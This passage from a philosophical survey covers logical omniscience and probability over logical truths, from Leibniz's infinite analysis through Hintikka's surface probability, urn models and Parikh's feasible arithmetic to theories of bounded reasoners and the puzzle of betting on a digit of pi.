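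That creates a difficulty, because even "Peter is Peter" becomes contingent. Rodriguez-Pereyra and Lodge accept this consequence, and cite Leibniz's remark in *On Freedom* that every truth about individual things depends on an infinite series of reasons. However, Leibniz also wrote to Hermann Conring in 1678 that he knew that A is A whatever A might mean, and Rodriguez-Pereyra and Lodge admit that they cannot explain the letter away.

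In *Complexity, Existence and Infinite Analysis*, Merlo argues instead that contingency has to do with existence, not with the complexity of concepts. Leibniz called "no pentagon exists" contingent, although the concept of a pentagon is finite. He also classed "I shall be what I shall be" as an identity, although he thought the concept of any person was infinite. On Merlo's reading, "Peter denies Christ" means that a Peter who denies Christ exists. Leibniz held that things exist because they are more perfect than the alternatives, so proving the statement would require comparing the actual world with infinitely many others. Finding "denier of Christ" early in the analysis of Peter's concept would not prove the statement, because Peter's definition does not include his existence.

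Merlo's account also explains why no finite number of comparisons exposes the corresponding falsehood, since more possible worlds always remain to consider. He concedes that comparison is not strictly analysis, which for Leibniz consists only of substituting definitions. But his account fits Leibniz's examples better than the consistency requirement does, and it keeps "Peter is Peter" necessary.

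### A reading in terms of algorithms

*Leibniz's Formal Theory of Contingency* starts instead from Leibniz's plans for an ideal language in which people could settle disputes by calculation. He also built a machine that could do arithmetic. Yet in a 1675 letter to Henry Oldenburg he predicted that even when his method was complete, people would still have to study nature by experiment, as Robert Boyle did. The essay therefore interprets a contingent truth as one for which no mechanical procedure, working from definitions alone, is guaranteed to find a proof. A lucky proof doesn't contradict this interpretation, because someone who finds a proof by luck has not followed such a procedure.

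Merlo doubts that the proof is guaranteed. He compares the analysis to drawing numbered marbles from an infinite bag, where someone who draws 150, 151, 152 and so on will never draw 2. The essay replies that these unlucky orders do not matter if some program can list every predicate in Peter's concept, since running that program will eventually produce any one of them. If no program can do this, no search is guaranteed to succeed, even though the predicates could be numbered in principle. The true sentences of arithmetic, for example, can be numbered, but no program lists exactly those sentences.

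This is an ingenious way to avoid both problems, but it makes the theory classify collections of truths, whereas Leibniz wanted to say of each truth separately whether it was contingent. If "Peter denies Christ" has even one finite proof, some program is guaranteed to produce it, namely the program that prints that proof. So only the whole collection of truths about Peter can lack such an algorithm.

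### Necessary truths without finite proofs

Leibniz's mathematical models count against his theory. The equation 1 + 1/3 + 1/6 + 1/10 + … = 2 is surely necessary if it is true, but adding the terms one by one never produces 2, so it should be contingent by the test of endless analysis. The essay on his formal theory conjectures that this worry prompted a marginal note in the *General Inquiries*, where Leibniz asks what to say about propositions that can be proved neither true nor false.

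Leibniz might have replied that the equation is not strictly true. He sometimes held that an infinite series has no sum, strictly speaking, and that such an equation means only that the finite sums come as close to 2 as we like. But if "Peter denies Christ" is analogous to the equation, it would not be strictly true either. He could instead have accepted that some truths of mathematics are contingent, as parts of the *General Inquiries* suggest, though few people would want to agree.

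A modern reader can prove the equation in a few lines. The kth term is 2/k − 2/(k + 1), so when we add the first n terms, everything cancels except 2 − 2/(n + 1). Lison (2019), in *What Does God Know but can’t Say*, objects that Leibniz's own calculus sums infinitely many parts in finitely many steps, so the analogy did his theory more harm than good. The objection seems right, because a statement can have a finite proof even if one way of analysing it never ends.

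Other arithmetical truths have no finite proof from the given axioms. PA does not prove that H's program never halts, although this is true, and necessarily true if truths about numbers are necessary. If every truth without a finite proof from PA is contingent, then it is contingent that this program never halts.

Whether something could have been otherwise should not depend on which axioms we choose, so Leibniz cannot be defended by adding "PA is consistent" to the axioms, even though the statement would then have a very short proof. Nor can we allow every true statement as an axiom, since every truth would then have a one-line proof and none would be contingent. Any single set of true axioms that includes PA and that a machine can recognise leaves some arithmetical truths unprovable. Martin (2013), in *Leibniz's Conceptions of Modal Necessity*, finds the conflict in Leibniz's own work,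 where necessity sometimes means truth in all cases and sometimes means having a finite proof. In arithmetic, a statement can be true in all cases without having a finite proof, so needing an infinite analysis does not make a truth contingent.

These objections do not undermine Leibniz's description of a falsehood that no finite stage of analysis exposes. H is an example, and it does not depend on complete concepts or on God's choice among worlds. Leibniz's contrast between irrational ratios and contingent truths is also useful. For the side and diagonal of a square, a reasoner can prove from the pattern of remainders that the subtraction will never end, and can then stop and draw the conclusion. PA never supplies such a proof for H. Leibniz thought that people who could not complete an analysis had to rely on experience and on the principle that nothing happens without a reason. Similarly,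 a reasoner limited to PA has to look outside PA's proofs for grounds to doubt H.

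## Finding contradictions by increasing the depth of analysis

In the 1960s Jaakko Hintikka devised an analysis of first-order sentences that has numbered stages, which gave a measure of progress that Leibniz's endless analysis lacked. Each stage describes the possible worlds in more detail than the last, and a mechanical check then removes some of the descriptions that contradict themselves. If a sentence is inconsistent, then after finitely many stages the check will have removed every description that makes it true. A reasoner can therefore divide its confidence among the remaining descriptions and revise its opinion as the analysis deepens.

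### Describing a world to a given depth

The depth of a sentence is the greatest number of its quantifiers that are nested inside one another. "Someone admires themselves" has depth 1, "someone admires everyone" has depth 2, and "everyone admires someone who admires everyone" has depth 3. Depth roughly measures how many individuals one must consider together to understand the sentence.

A constituent of depth d describes a whole world as completely as d nested quantifiers allow. Suppose the language has a single relation, "admires". At depth 1 we can consider only one person at a time, so there are two kinds of person, those who admire themselves and those who do not. A constituent specifies, for each kind, whether anyone of that kind exists, so there are four constituents. One of them describes an empty world, which standard logic excludes.

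At depth 2 we describe each person x by their relations to a second person y. There are eight kinds of y, depending on whether x admires y, y admires x, and y admires y. A full description of x states whether x admires x and which of the eight kinds of y exist, so there are 2 × 2^8 = 512 kinds of x. A constituent of depth 2 states which of these 512 kinds exist, so there are 2^512 constituents, or about 10^154. *A note on distributive normal forms* recasts constituents as nested sets, so that a constituent of depth 2 is a set of kinds of person, each containing a set of kinds of second person.

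Huang (2020) points out in *Elementary Logic in Linear Space* that a list of the individuals in a world could be infinite, but a world can also be described by the kinds of individual in it. At each depth there are finitely many of these descriptions, called constituents, and each has finite length.

Hintikka showed that every sentence is equivalent to its distributive normal form, a list of constituents of the same depth joined by "or". For example, the normal form of "someone admires everyone" contains the constituents in which at least one existing kind of x admires every kind of y that exists relative to x. Exactly one constituent of each depth is true in any given world.

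### Trivial and hidden inconsistency

Many constituents describe impossible worlds. The person y can be the same person as x. So if x admires x, there must be a y such that x admires y, y admires x and y admires y, namely x. If x does not admire x, there must be a y for which all three are false. Half of the 512 descriptions of x omit the entry they need, and a constituent that includes any of these 256 descriptions contradicts itself. Only 2^256 of the 2^512 constituents, fewer than one in 10^77, include none of them. *Formulas of first-order logic in distributive normal form* proves more generally that the vast majority of constituents are inconsistent.

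Another check uses the fact that the order in which we consider people doesn't matter. Suppose a constituent includes only kinds of x who admire themselves, but one of these kinds has a y who does not. This y is also a person, so it should appear among the kinds of x. In general, the check deletes each layer of quantifiers in turn and requires the same result each time.

A constituent that fails such checks is trivially inconsistent. Both checks only compare parts of a finite description, so a machine can carry them out. But some inconsistent constituents pass both checks. To find these, Hintikka expands a constituent to a greater depth, rewriting it as a list of deeper constituents that add more individuals to the description. The original is equivalent to the claim that one of its expansions is true.

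The central theorem is that a constituent is inconsistent exactly when, at some depth, all its expansions are trivially inconsistent. One direction is easy, since a constituent must be inconsistent if all its expansions are. The harder direction guarantees that checking for trivial inconsistency at increasing depths will expose every inconsistent constituent at a finite depth. *On Learning to Prove* (2019) credits the theorem to a 1965 paper by Hintikka, but warns that some definitions of trivial inconsistency are too weak for it to hold.

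No computable function gives an upper bound on the depth required to find a contradiction. For any program e, the sentence "the axioms of Robinson arithmetic hold, and e never halts" is inconsistent exactly when e halts. Given a computable bound, one could expand the sentence's constituents to that depth, check all the expansions, and so solve the halting problem.

### Surface and depth probability

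In *Surface Information and Depth Information* (Hintikka, 1970), the amount of information in a sentence depends on how much weight falls on the alternatives it excludes. The weights can come from either of two probabilities:

- The surface probability at depth d divides a total weight of 1 among the constituents of depth d that are not trivially inconsistent. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the constituents in its normal form.
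- The depth probability puts all the weight on consistent constituents, and so gives weight 0 to every inconsistent one, however well hidden.

Depth probability is the coherent probability of a logically omniscient reasoner. With equal weights, nobody could compute it in general, because the calculation would reveal which constituents were inconsistent. Surface probability needs only the mechanical checks. It lets a reasoner give positive probability to an inconsistent sentence that the checks have not yet exposed, and probability less than 1 to a theorem. Hintikka's example of such a theorem joins all the consistent constituents of some depth with "or". It appears to convey information because it excludes inconsistent constituents that still look possible. As the depth increases, the checks remove those constituents and the apparent information disappears.

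Surface probability also avoids the absurd bet on the googolth digit of π. At each depth, surface probabilities add up in the usual way, but they reflect only the contradictions found so far. "The digit is odd and I do not win a billion dollars" can therefore keep its probability until the analysis is deep enough to refute the claim about the digit.

How opinions change along the way depends on the rule for moving weight. Suppose only two constituents, A and B, remain at some depth, each with weight 1/2 and four expansions. The checks then remove three of A's expansions and none of B's. If the reasoner divides the weight equally among the five that remain, A falls to 1/5 and B rises to 4/5. If weight instead passes to the nearest remaining relatives, A's last expansion receives the whole 1/2, so A stays at 1/2 until that expansion also fails. A then falls to 0 and B rises to 1.

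Hintikka thought that most natural ways of weighting would yield similar results. In this example they agree once the checks have shown A to be inconsistent, but they would give different odds to someone who has to bet earlier. Counting the remaining expansions at least makes use of partial progress, but it's unclear how informative the count is. Almost all constituents are inconsistent, so a consistent description will also lose most of its expansions, and nothing guarantees that an inconsistent one will lose them faster.

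Passing weight to the nearest relatives has a different advantage, because it makes the probability of any sentence stay fixed after finitely many changes. There are finitely many constituents at any depth d, and their weights change only when the checks show that one of them is inconsistent. The reasoner can compute each successive probability, but it cannot in general tell which change is the last.

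Neither rule explains the odds that people give. A wrong claim about the 10^100th digit of π contradicts Robinson arithmetic, so it will eventually lose all its weight. Until then, we have no reason to expect the ten possible claims to have equal weights, because the weights come from counting descriptions, not from how often digits occur.

### Huang's tree of constituents

Huang arranges the constituents in a tree, which lets us write such a distribution explicitly. The single constituent of depth 0, a tautology, is at the top. Each constituent's children are more detailed versions of it, with one extra layer of quantifiers. A distribution gives the top constituent weight 1 and divides each constituent's weight among its children, for instance equally. The weights at each depth then add up to 1, and a sentence has the same probability whether we calculate it at its own depth or at a greater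 one.

A consistent constituent belongs under exactly one constituent of the previous depth, but an inconsistent one implies everything and so can be an expansion of several. To choose a parent for an inconsistent constituent, Huang deletes its innermost layer of quantifiers. If the result is a constituent of the previous depth, that becomes the parent. Otherwise the choice is arbitrary. The choice doesn't affect which sentences are consistent, but it can affect surface probabilities, because an inconsistent constituent has weight until the checks remove it.

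Deduction then moves weight around the tree without changing the total. Huang compares this to the conservation of energy in a physical system. His paper also treats each sentence as a vector with one dimension for every constituent, so sentences that share no constituents are at right angles. A proof then decomposes a sentence into its components. Counterexamples approximate a theory from below, by showing which sentences belong to it, and examples of models approximate it from above.

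No reasoner could carry out the full calculation, even for tiny languages. With "admires" as the only relation, there are about 10^154 constituents at depth 2. At depth 3, the number of kinds of x is 2 to the power 2^35 + 1, and the number of constituents is 2 to the power of that. Huang calls the number of dimensions astronomic. The method shows that a computable probability can treat hidden contradictions as open possibilities and be corrected later, but a person with limited time couldn't use it to set odds.

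### H at every depth

The theorem about constituents covers only inconsistent sentences, and H is consistent. But Robinson arithmetic (Q) has only seven axioms, so we can join them with H into a single sentence, "Q and H". Constituents contain no function symbols, so we replace functions such as addition with relations such as "z is the sum of x and y". The resulting sentence has some fixed depth k.

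The sentence "Q and H" is true in the nonstandard model M, which satisfies H and all of PA's axioms. At every depth, one constituent describes M correctly. Because it is true of a structure, this constituent is consistent, and the checks never remove it. From depth k onwards, the constituent describing M is in the normal form of "Q and H", so some of the descriptions that make H true remain however deep the analysis goes.

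If weight starts in equal shares and passes to the nearest relatives, the probability of "Q and H" cannot approach 0. The constituent of depth k that describes M starts with positive weight, never loses any, and may gain some when its neighbours are found contradictory. The same is true of the constituent that describes the ordinary numbers, in which Q holds and H is false. The probability of H given Q therefore settles at a value strictly between 0 and 1, although H is false.

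With an equal division among all the remaining constituents at each depth, the share of those that make H true could conceivably shrink towards 0. But this would depend on how many expansions each side happened to have, since the checks would never have found a contradiction in H. The share of those that make H false could just as well shrink instead.

We can also add any finite number of PA's induction axioms to Q without affecting the argument, because M satisfies them all. In Huang's tree, a path that passes only through consistent constituents never ends and describes a world in unlimited detail. One such path describes the ordinary numbers, and another describes M. The two paths separate at depth k at the latest, and both remain open at every depth below that.

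If e does halt, "Q and e never halts" has no model, and a patient reasoner will eventually give it probability 0. Adding the axiom "PA is consistent" would also remove every constituent that makes H true, but the reasoner would then get the answer from the axiom rather than from deeper analysis.

### Urn models

No ordinary structure satisfies a constituent with a hidden contradiction, even though the constituent looks like a description of a world. Veikko Rantala's *Urn models* (1975) introduced a kind of structure in which some contradictory sentences are true.

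The idea comes from reading a sentence as a game in which two players draw individuals from an urn. One player defends the sentence and draws an individual for each "some", and the opponent draws one for each "every". The sentence is true if the defender can always win. In ordinary logic, every individual is back in the urn before the next draw. In a changing urn model, the individuals in the urn may differ from one draw to the next.

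The sentence "everything is F, and on a second draw something is not F" would be true if someone added an individual that was not F to the urn after the first draw. In Rantala's definition, as Jago presents it, the urn is full at the first draw, and after that it can only lose individuals and get them back. This rules out the first example but allows "something is not F, and on a second draw everything is F", which is true of an urn with one F and one non-F if the non-F disappears after the first draw. Written with ordinary quantifiers, the second sentence is the contradiction "some x is not F, and for every x, every y is F".

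Changes at a later draw are harder to notice. In an example adapted from Jago, Ann admires herself and Bob, while Bob admires only himself. The sentence "Everyone admires someone who admires everyone" is false, since the only person Bob admires is himself, and he does not admire Ann. But suppose that both people are in the urn for the first two draws and Ann is missing from the third. Whomever the opponent draws first, the defender can draw Bob, because both people admire him. The opponent then has to draw Bob, the only person left in the urn, and Bob admires himself. The sentence is therefore true in this urn model, although every sentence of depth 1 or 2 has the same truth value there as in the ordinary model.

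Hintikka (1975), in *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, used urn models to explain how people can fail to know the consequences of what they know. In his original epistemic logic, a person knows a sentence if it is true in every world that their knowledge leaves open. All those worlds obey the laws of logic, so everyone knows every theorem. Hintikka changed this by allowing the knowledge of a person whose competence reaches depth d to leave open any urn model that stays full for the first d draws. He described these as "options which only look possible but which contain hidden contradictions". A theorem of greater depth can be false in such a model, and then the person does not know it.

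He justified this by arguing that understanding a sentence of depth d requires considering at most d draws, and that no rule of logic requires considering more. Max Cresswell's *Urn models* (1982) later defined truth in these models without games and gave axioms from which every sentence true in all of them can be derived. Urn models therefore have their own logic, which is weaker than ordinary logic.

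### Objections to impossible worlds

Some philosophers find it hard to see how there could be impossible worlds. Jago (2013), in *Impossible Worlds*, agrees that none could exist in the way ours does, because a real world containing a round square would contain a real object that was both round and not round. He concludes that impossible worlds must be representations, such as sets of sentences, since an inconsistent description can exist even if nothing fits it. Constituents are representations because they are sentences. Urn models can also be representations, since they are ordinary mathematical objects that represent an impossible world only when we take the changing urn to be fixed.

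In his earlier paper, Jago raises two objections to Hintikka's use of these models. One is that urn models change the behaviour of "every" and "some" but not of "and", "or" and "not". Every tautology that uses only these connectives is therefore true in all urn models, so everyone still counts as knowing all of them, including those too long for anyone to read. The theory of constituents has a similar gap. Hintikka notes that no constituent is inconsistent if the language has only one-place predicates such as "is F", so in that case a deduction removes no constituents, however hard it was to find. *The Scandal of Deduction* (2008) dismisses the distinction between surface and depth information as useless for measuring what people learn from deduction.

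One reply is to measure depth differently. D'Agostino and Larese (2023) also find conceptual and technical difficulties in Hintikka's work, and propose depth-bounded first-order logics that extend a system for "and", "or" and "not". *A Logic-based Tractable Approximation of Probability* (2022) applies the original system to probability. A reasoner starts from the information it has and can split a case in two by supposing that a further statement is true in one branch and false in the other. Depth is the number of these splits the reasoner may nest, and the approximation to ordinary probability improves as this limit rises. This reply seems to meet the objection about tautologies, because a tautology that needs more splits than the limit allows is not yet certain, but it does so by giving up the idea that all the difficulty of logic comes from quantifiers.

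Jago's other objection is that depth is a poor measure of a person's competence. Suppose a mathematician has just proved a theorem of depth n. If her competence is at least n, Hintikka's model implies that she knows every unrelated sentence of depth n − 1 that follows from what she already knew. But proving one theorem does not give her all that knowledge. If her competence is less than n, it is unclear what the number measures, since she understood and proved a sentence of depth n.

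This criticism seems right for a theory of human knowledge. It is a weaker objection to surface probability, where d can measure how far a particular calculation has gone. A reasoner may have analysed one sentence to depth 5 and another only to depth 2. However, probabilities from different depths need not be consistent with each other, so the reasoner would have to analyse related sentences to the same depth before betting on them.

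Bjerring (2010), in *Non-Ideal Epistemic Spaces*, raises a more general problem. He wants to model people who are logically competent but not omniscient. Such people might doubt Fermat's Last Theorem but would never accept an obvious contradiction, so the worlds they leave open must include some impossible worlds but no obviously impossible ones. Bjerring argues that such a collection of worlds is "hard, if not impossible to find".

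The difficulty arises when worlds are complete, meaning that for every sentence, either it or its negation is true there. Suppose a long proof made of simple steps derives a contradiction from the sentences true in some world. If every line of the proof is true in that world, so is the explicit contradiction at the end. Otherwise, the first false line follows in one simple step from lines that are true. In both cases the world contains an obvious contradiction. A person who recognises every one-step contradiction will therefore rule out all the impossible worlds and be omniscient again. If we leave the obviously impossible worlds in, the person may fail to know even the simplest truths of logic.

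The urn that loses its only non-F is a case of this. "Something is not F" is true there, but "whatever you draw first, something on the second draw is not F" is false. In ordinary logic, the second sentence follows from the first by adding a quantifier whose variable is never used. Hintikka could answer that this step increases the depth from 1 to 2, so someone who considers only one draw at a time never takes it. As D'Agostino and Larese explain, he held that some inferences are informative because they introduce new individuals into the argument. That is plausible for a proof that requires keeping track of many individuals and their relations, but hard to believe here, since the second draw adds nothing that anyone needs to think about. In his 1970 paper, Hintikka mentions a finer measure of depth, which counts nested quantifiers only if relations link their variables. This would give both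 sentences depth 1, but urn models still count every draw.

A better reply is to do without complete worlds. A constituent of depth d leaves open any question of greater depth that its expansions answer differently. When we go through a proof that the constituent is inconsistent, we may reach lines that are neither true nor false according to it, so there need not be a first false line. Surface probability can therefore give weight to a description with no obvious contradiction. But until the reasoner goes deeper, it has no probability for many of the deeper sentences. Bjerring also discusses incomplete worlds and thinks they have their own problems.

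Jago has proposed a different way to exclude only the obvious impossibilities, using proof rules to relate worlds to one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) notes the worry that a proof's length may not correspond well to how obvious its conclusion is. The same worry applies to theories that count inference steps.

These objections do not affect what the method implies about H, because M is an ordinary structure, in which every individual stays available at every draw. A reasoner who excluded every impossible world, obvious or not, would still have M among the possibilities.

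## Reasoners limited to a number of inference steps

Hintikka measured the depth of an analysis by how many individuals the reasoner considers together. Counting inference steps better reflects the limits of a person working by hand or a computer with a deadline. When steps are limited, even an inconsistent theory can be safe to use, as long as nobody reasons far enough to reach the contradiction.

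### A contradiction too distant to do harm

Rohit Parikh's *Existence and feasibility in arithmetic* (1971) presents such a theory. The paper opens with a quotation about how quickly exponentiation leads to numbers far larger than any in experience, such as 67^(257^729). That number has about 10^1757 digits, and the quotation asks what it means to claim that a numeral for it exists. Parikh's theory adds a new word, "feasible", to ordinary arithmetic, with three axioms:

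- 0 is feasible.
- If n is feasible, so is n + 1.
- A certain very large number, θ, is not feasible.

If we start from 0 and use the second axiom θ times, we can prove that θ is feasible, which contradicts the third axiom. The theory does not allow induction on the word "feasible", because that would produce the contradiction at once. Parikh nevertheless showed that sufficiently short proofs in the theory prove only true statements of arithmetic, as Carbone reports in *Cycling in Proofs and Feasibility* (1999).

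If a proof applies the second axiom only to particular numbers, and does so fewer than θ times, there is some number j below θ to which it never applies the axiom. We can then read "feasible" as "no greater than j", so that 0 is feasible and θ is not. The second axiom fails only at j, where the proof does not use it. Everything the proof relies on is therefore true, and so is any conclusion it reaches about numbers that doesn't mention feasibility.

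The theory is not safe with θ = 2^1000, even though nobody could write a proof with 2^1000 steps, because a proof can reason about all feasible numbers at once. Call x "good" if adding 2^x to any feasible number gives a feasible number. Then 0 is good, because 2^0 is 1. If x is good, so is x + 1, because adding 2^(x+1) is the same as adding 2^x twice. After a thousand steps we know that 1,000 is good, and so that 2^1000 is feasible.

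The good numbers obey the same first two axioms as the feasible ones, so we can repeat the construction. Call x "very good" if adding 2^x to any good number gives a good number. We can now prove in a thousand steps that 1,000 is very good, so 2^1000 is good and 2^(2^1000) is feasible. Each further layer takes a few more lines and adds another exponential. So θ has to exceed a tower of exponentials whose height is about the length of the longest proof we want to allow.

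With θ that large, the theory is safe even against general reasoning. A standard procedure called cut elimination replaces general steps with particular ones, and the argument about j then applies. The procedure can lengthen a proof by a tower of exponentials, but θ is large enough that the longer proof still uses the second axiom fewer than θ times. Buss's *Bounded Arithmetic, Proof Complexity and Two Papers of Parikh* surveys later work on feasible arithmetic and the lengths of proofs.

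Sazonov (1995) adopts the same postulates with a power of 2 as the infeasible number. *Ultrafinitism*, a post on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics, takes 2^1000 as the limit and notes that products of feasible numbers cannot all be feasible, since 2^1000 is a product of a thousand 2s. In *unsurveyability*, another post on the list, Silver (1998) quotes Sazonov's claim that the shortest contradiction in theories of this kind is longer than about 2^1000. If 2^1000 is the infeasible number, the claim can be true only if the theory also restricts the rules of proof, because ordinary logic allows the thousand-step argument.

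Parikh's axioms have the form of the sorites paradox, in which removing one grain from a heap always leaves a heap, yet removing grains one by one eventually leaves none. The paradox is a problem for strict finitists, who accept only what someone could construct or verify in practice. Gorbow and Linnebo (2026), in *Feasible constructivism*, propose to replace "possible in practice" with "computable in polynomial time", meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. This avoids naming a largest feasible number, but it classifies families of problems, not single questions. Finding the 10^100th digit of π is a single calculation, and some polynomial is large enough to bound the time of any single calculation, so a bettor still needs a limit on the actual number of steps.

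### The collapse problem

Bjerring and Skipper show in *A dynamic solution to the problem of logical omniscience* that a reasoner is omniscient if it believes whatever follows from its beliefs in n steps or fewer, even when n is 1. This is the obvious way to describe the beliefs of a reasoner that can carry out n steps. But if the reasoner believes the premises of a proof, it must also believe the first line, then the next, which follows from its beliefs in one step, and so on to the conclusion. Bjerring used much the same argument about impossible worlds.

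Suppose a reasoner's probabilities satisfy P(A) ≤ P(B) whenever B follows from A in one step. Chaining these inequalities gives P(A) ≤ P(B) for every consequence B of A, however remote. Allowing the probability to fall by up to 0.001 at each step would remove any constraint on the conclusion of a thousand-step proof, but it would also allow the reasoner to lose a little confidence at every step of an argument it has followed and checked.

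Bjerring and Skipper's solution is to separate what a person believes from what they can infer. Someone who sees heavy snow, and believes they should wear a winter jacket when it snows, may not yet believe they should wear one now. But they can answer immediately if asked, because the question prompts the inference. In their model, a person therefore *can come to* believe anything within n inference steps of what they now believe.

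Limiting a reasoner to n steps does not collapse into logical omniscience, because n steps followed by another n steps may add up to more than n. If the only rule is to infer A from "A and B", then "(A and B) and (A and B)" leads to "A and B" in one step and to A in two. A person who can take only one step can reach "A and B" but not A. Bjerring and Skipper prove that the steps add up in the general case too. If someone can come to believe p after one step and "p implies q" after two, they can come to believe q after four, counting the final inference.

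In response to the collapse, Jago accepts that anyone who is not omniscient must miss some trivial consequence of what they know, but he holds that it is never determinate which one. On Bjerring and Skipper's account, by contrast, we can say exactly what a person has missed, and the person is still competent because they can correct any such oversight when it matters.

In *Bayesianism for non-ideal agents*, Skipper and Bjerring extend the model to probabilities. They divide a total weight of 1 among worlds, which may be incomplete or contradictory. The probability of A is the total weight of the worlds in which A is true. Reasoning adds sentences to a world without changing its weight. Suppose a world with weight 0.6 contains A and "A implies B", and a world with weight 0.4 contains only "A implies B". At first B has probability 0. One step adds B to the first world, which raises B's probability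 to 0.6, the same as A's. In general, if B is within n steps of A, the reasoner can make B at least as probable as A by taking those steps.

The impossible worlds are essential here. *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* (Halpern and Pucella, 2007) compares them with three other ways to describe someone who is not omniscient: listing what the person knows, requiring that the person be aware of a sentence before knowing it, and giving the person an algorithm that answers "yes", "no" or "?". All four can describe the same states of knowledge if a person may consider no world possible. But to assign probabilities, a person must consider at least one world possible, and the four approaches then differ in what they can describe. No world that obeys the laws of arithmetic has a wrong digit of π, so a reasoner who gives weight only to such worlds cannot give a wrong digit a positive probability.

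Skipper and Bjerring's model raises the probability of a conclusion when the reasoner derives it, but doesn't lower the probability of a claim when the reasoner refutes it. Suppose the 10^100th digit of π is even, and the reasoner starts with half the weight on worlds in which it is odd and half on worlds in which it is even. With enough steps, the reasoner can add "the digit is even" to every world and become certain of it. But worlds never lose sentences or weight, so "the digit is odd" keeps its probability of 1/2. Bjerring and Skipper leave open what a reasoner should do when it discovers that its beliefs conflict. Hintikka's surface probability deals with refutation by removing all the weight from a description once the checks have refuted it.

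### When knowledge has a feasible proof

In *Logical omniscience as infeasibility*, Artemov and Kuznets (2014) test whether a reasoner could feasibly have acquired the knowledge a theory attributes to it, without choosing a value of n. A theory that fails the test describes an omniscient reasoner. To pass the weak version, a theory must have a polynomial P such that, whenever it establishes "the agent knows F", F has a proof no longer than P(s), where s is the length of the whole assertion "the agent knows F". The strong version requires a fast algorithm that constructs the proof from the assertion.

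They measure against the assertion that F is known, not against F alone, because stating a theorem does not help anyone prove it. For centuries people could state Fermat's Last Theorem without knowing it was true. By contrast, the proof-checking program Coq has produced a formal object for the four colour theorem from which a computer can reconstruct the whole proof, even if no person could.

Standard epistemic logic almost certainly fails both tests. It proves "the agent knows F" for every tautology F, and this assertion is only one symbol longer than F. If the logic passed the weak test, every tautology would have a proof whose length is polynomial in the length of the tautology. The complexity classes NP and co-NP would then be equal, which most complexity theorists think is false. Passing the strong test would require P = NP.

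One remedy is a logic whose assertions include the number of steps, in the form "the agent knows F after n steps". The agent knows each axiom after one step. If it knows "A implies B" after n steps and A after m, it knows B after n + m + 1. Artemov and Kuznets prove that every provable assertion of this form has a derivation of at most n lines. If n counts towards the length of the assertion, the logic passes the weak test when proofs are measured by their number of lines. To pass the strong test, its assertions must also specify how the steps fit together and which axioms they use. Justification logic meets this requirement because each claim to knowledge includes a term describing its proof.

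These tests explain why an adult can know how to avoid losing at noughts and crosses while nobody knows how to avoid losing at chess, a difference that standard epistemic logic cannot express. But they do not determine how many steps a particular reasoner can carry out. A theory can pass even if its agent knows the 10^100th digit of π after N steps for some enormous N, because including N in the assertion adds N to its length. Artemov and Kuznets stress that this would not work if N were written in ordinary decimal notation, which is much shorter.

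### Odds for a reasoner who has not finished

Hacking proposed in 1967 that an implication should constrain a person's probabilities only when the person recognises it. As Skipper and Bjerring present it, a statement is personally possible for someone who does not know that it is false. The rule P(A) ≤ P(B) applies only if "A and not B" is not personally possible. Someone who knows only that the 10^100th digit of π is odd or even, but not both, must give the two claims probabilities that add up to 1, but can give each 1/2.

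The usual argument for full coherence is that a bookmaker can sell an incoherent bettor a set of bets, known as a Dutch book, that is certain to lose money. Hacking replied that the bookmaker should know no more than the bettor. A bookmaker who has computed the digit can be sure of winning against someone who has not, but so can one who has seen how a coin landed, and we do not call the loser irrational in that case.

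Hacking did not require people to recognise even simple implications, because he thought such requirements would lead back to omniscience. Ellery Eells objected in 1985 that people would then count as rational however obvious their incoherence, as long as they had not noticed it. Dogramaci's *Solving the Problem of Logical Omniscience* (2018) amends the proposal to address this objection. P(A) ≤ P(B) now applies if the person has considered both statements, or ought to have, and *can* know that "A and not B" is false, so refusing to draw an easy conclusion does not excuse incoherence. Dogramaci assumes that we can know the results of simple deductive steps, but cannot know remote consequences, such as Fermat's theorem, without a proof.

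The collapse does not follow, because the requirement covers only statements that the person has considered or ought to have considered, and nobody considers every line of a very long calculation. Dogramaci also gives rules for changing one's mind. If A turns out to imply B, and B has the lower probability, the person must raise the probability of B or lower that of A. Someone who has derived an absurdity from A can therefore respond by giving up A, an option that Skipper and Bjerring's model lacks.

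In 1983 Daniel Garber proposed assigning probabilities to implications. A reasoner works in a local language, built from the sentences relevant to the problem, and treats "A implies B" as another basic sentence whose truth is unknown. A physicist can then learn that a theory implies some evidence the way they would learn the result of an experiment. For a program that computes the 10^100th digit of π, the basic sentences might be "the program outputs 0", "the program outputs 1" and so on, each with probability 1/10. When the program finishes, the reasoner conditions on the result.

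Eells objected to Garber that even a small language contains extremely complicated tautologies built with "and", "or" and "not", and that Garber's reasoner must be certain of them all. Haim Gaifman's 2004 work on reasoning with limited resources also assigns probabilities locally, to the arithmetical sentences under consideration, and considers only logical relations that limited deduction can establish. Skipper and Bjerring doubt that restricting the language is the right approach, since people fail to be omniscient because they cannot reason for long enough, not because they have too few sentences to reason about.

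Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, suggest measuring incoherence by degree. They take up a challenge from the statistician Leonard Savage, who asked how to represent uncertainty so that one can learn just by thinking or computing. Suppose a bettor will pay 60 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if a given digit is odd, and 60 cents for one that pays $1 if it is even. Together the tickets cost $1.20 and pay $1, so the bettor is sure to lose a sixth of the outlay. A bettor who pays 51 cents for each ticket is also incoherent, but much less so, because the sure loss is less than 2 per cent.

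This comparison gives a bettor a reason to correct large inconsistencies before small ones, which dividing prices into coherent and incoherent does not. But it cannot reveal everything wrong with the prices. At 50 cents each, the two tickets together produce no loss, but one of them is worthless, and anyone who knew the digit could sell the bettor only that one. The bettor would have to compute the digit to calculate this part of the incoherence.

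None of these proposals explains why people give each digit a probability of 1/10. The probabilities of the ten exclusive possibilities must add up to 1, but they also do so if one digit gets 0.91 and each of the others gets 0.01. Limiting the implications that a reasoner must respect permits reasonable odds but doesn't determine them.

### The explosion objection

The puzzle about π and the billion dollars is a general objection to giving logical claims probabilities strictly between 0 and 1. Let O be the claim that the 10^100th digit of π is odd, and suppose that a bettor gives O probability 1/2 and the axioms of arithmetic probability 1. If the digit is even, O contradicts the axioms, so together they imply every statement, by the principle of explosion. Every statement, even "1 + 1 = 3", must then have a probability of at least 1/2. If the digit is odd, the same argument applies to the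 claim that it is even.

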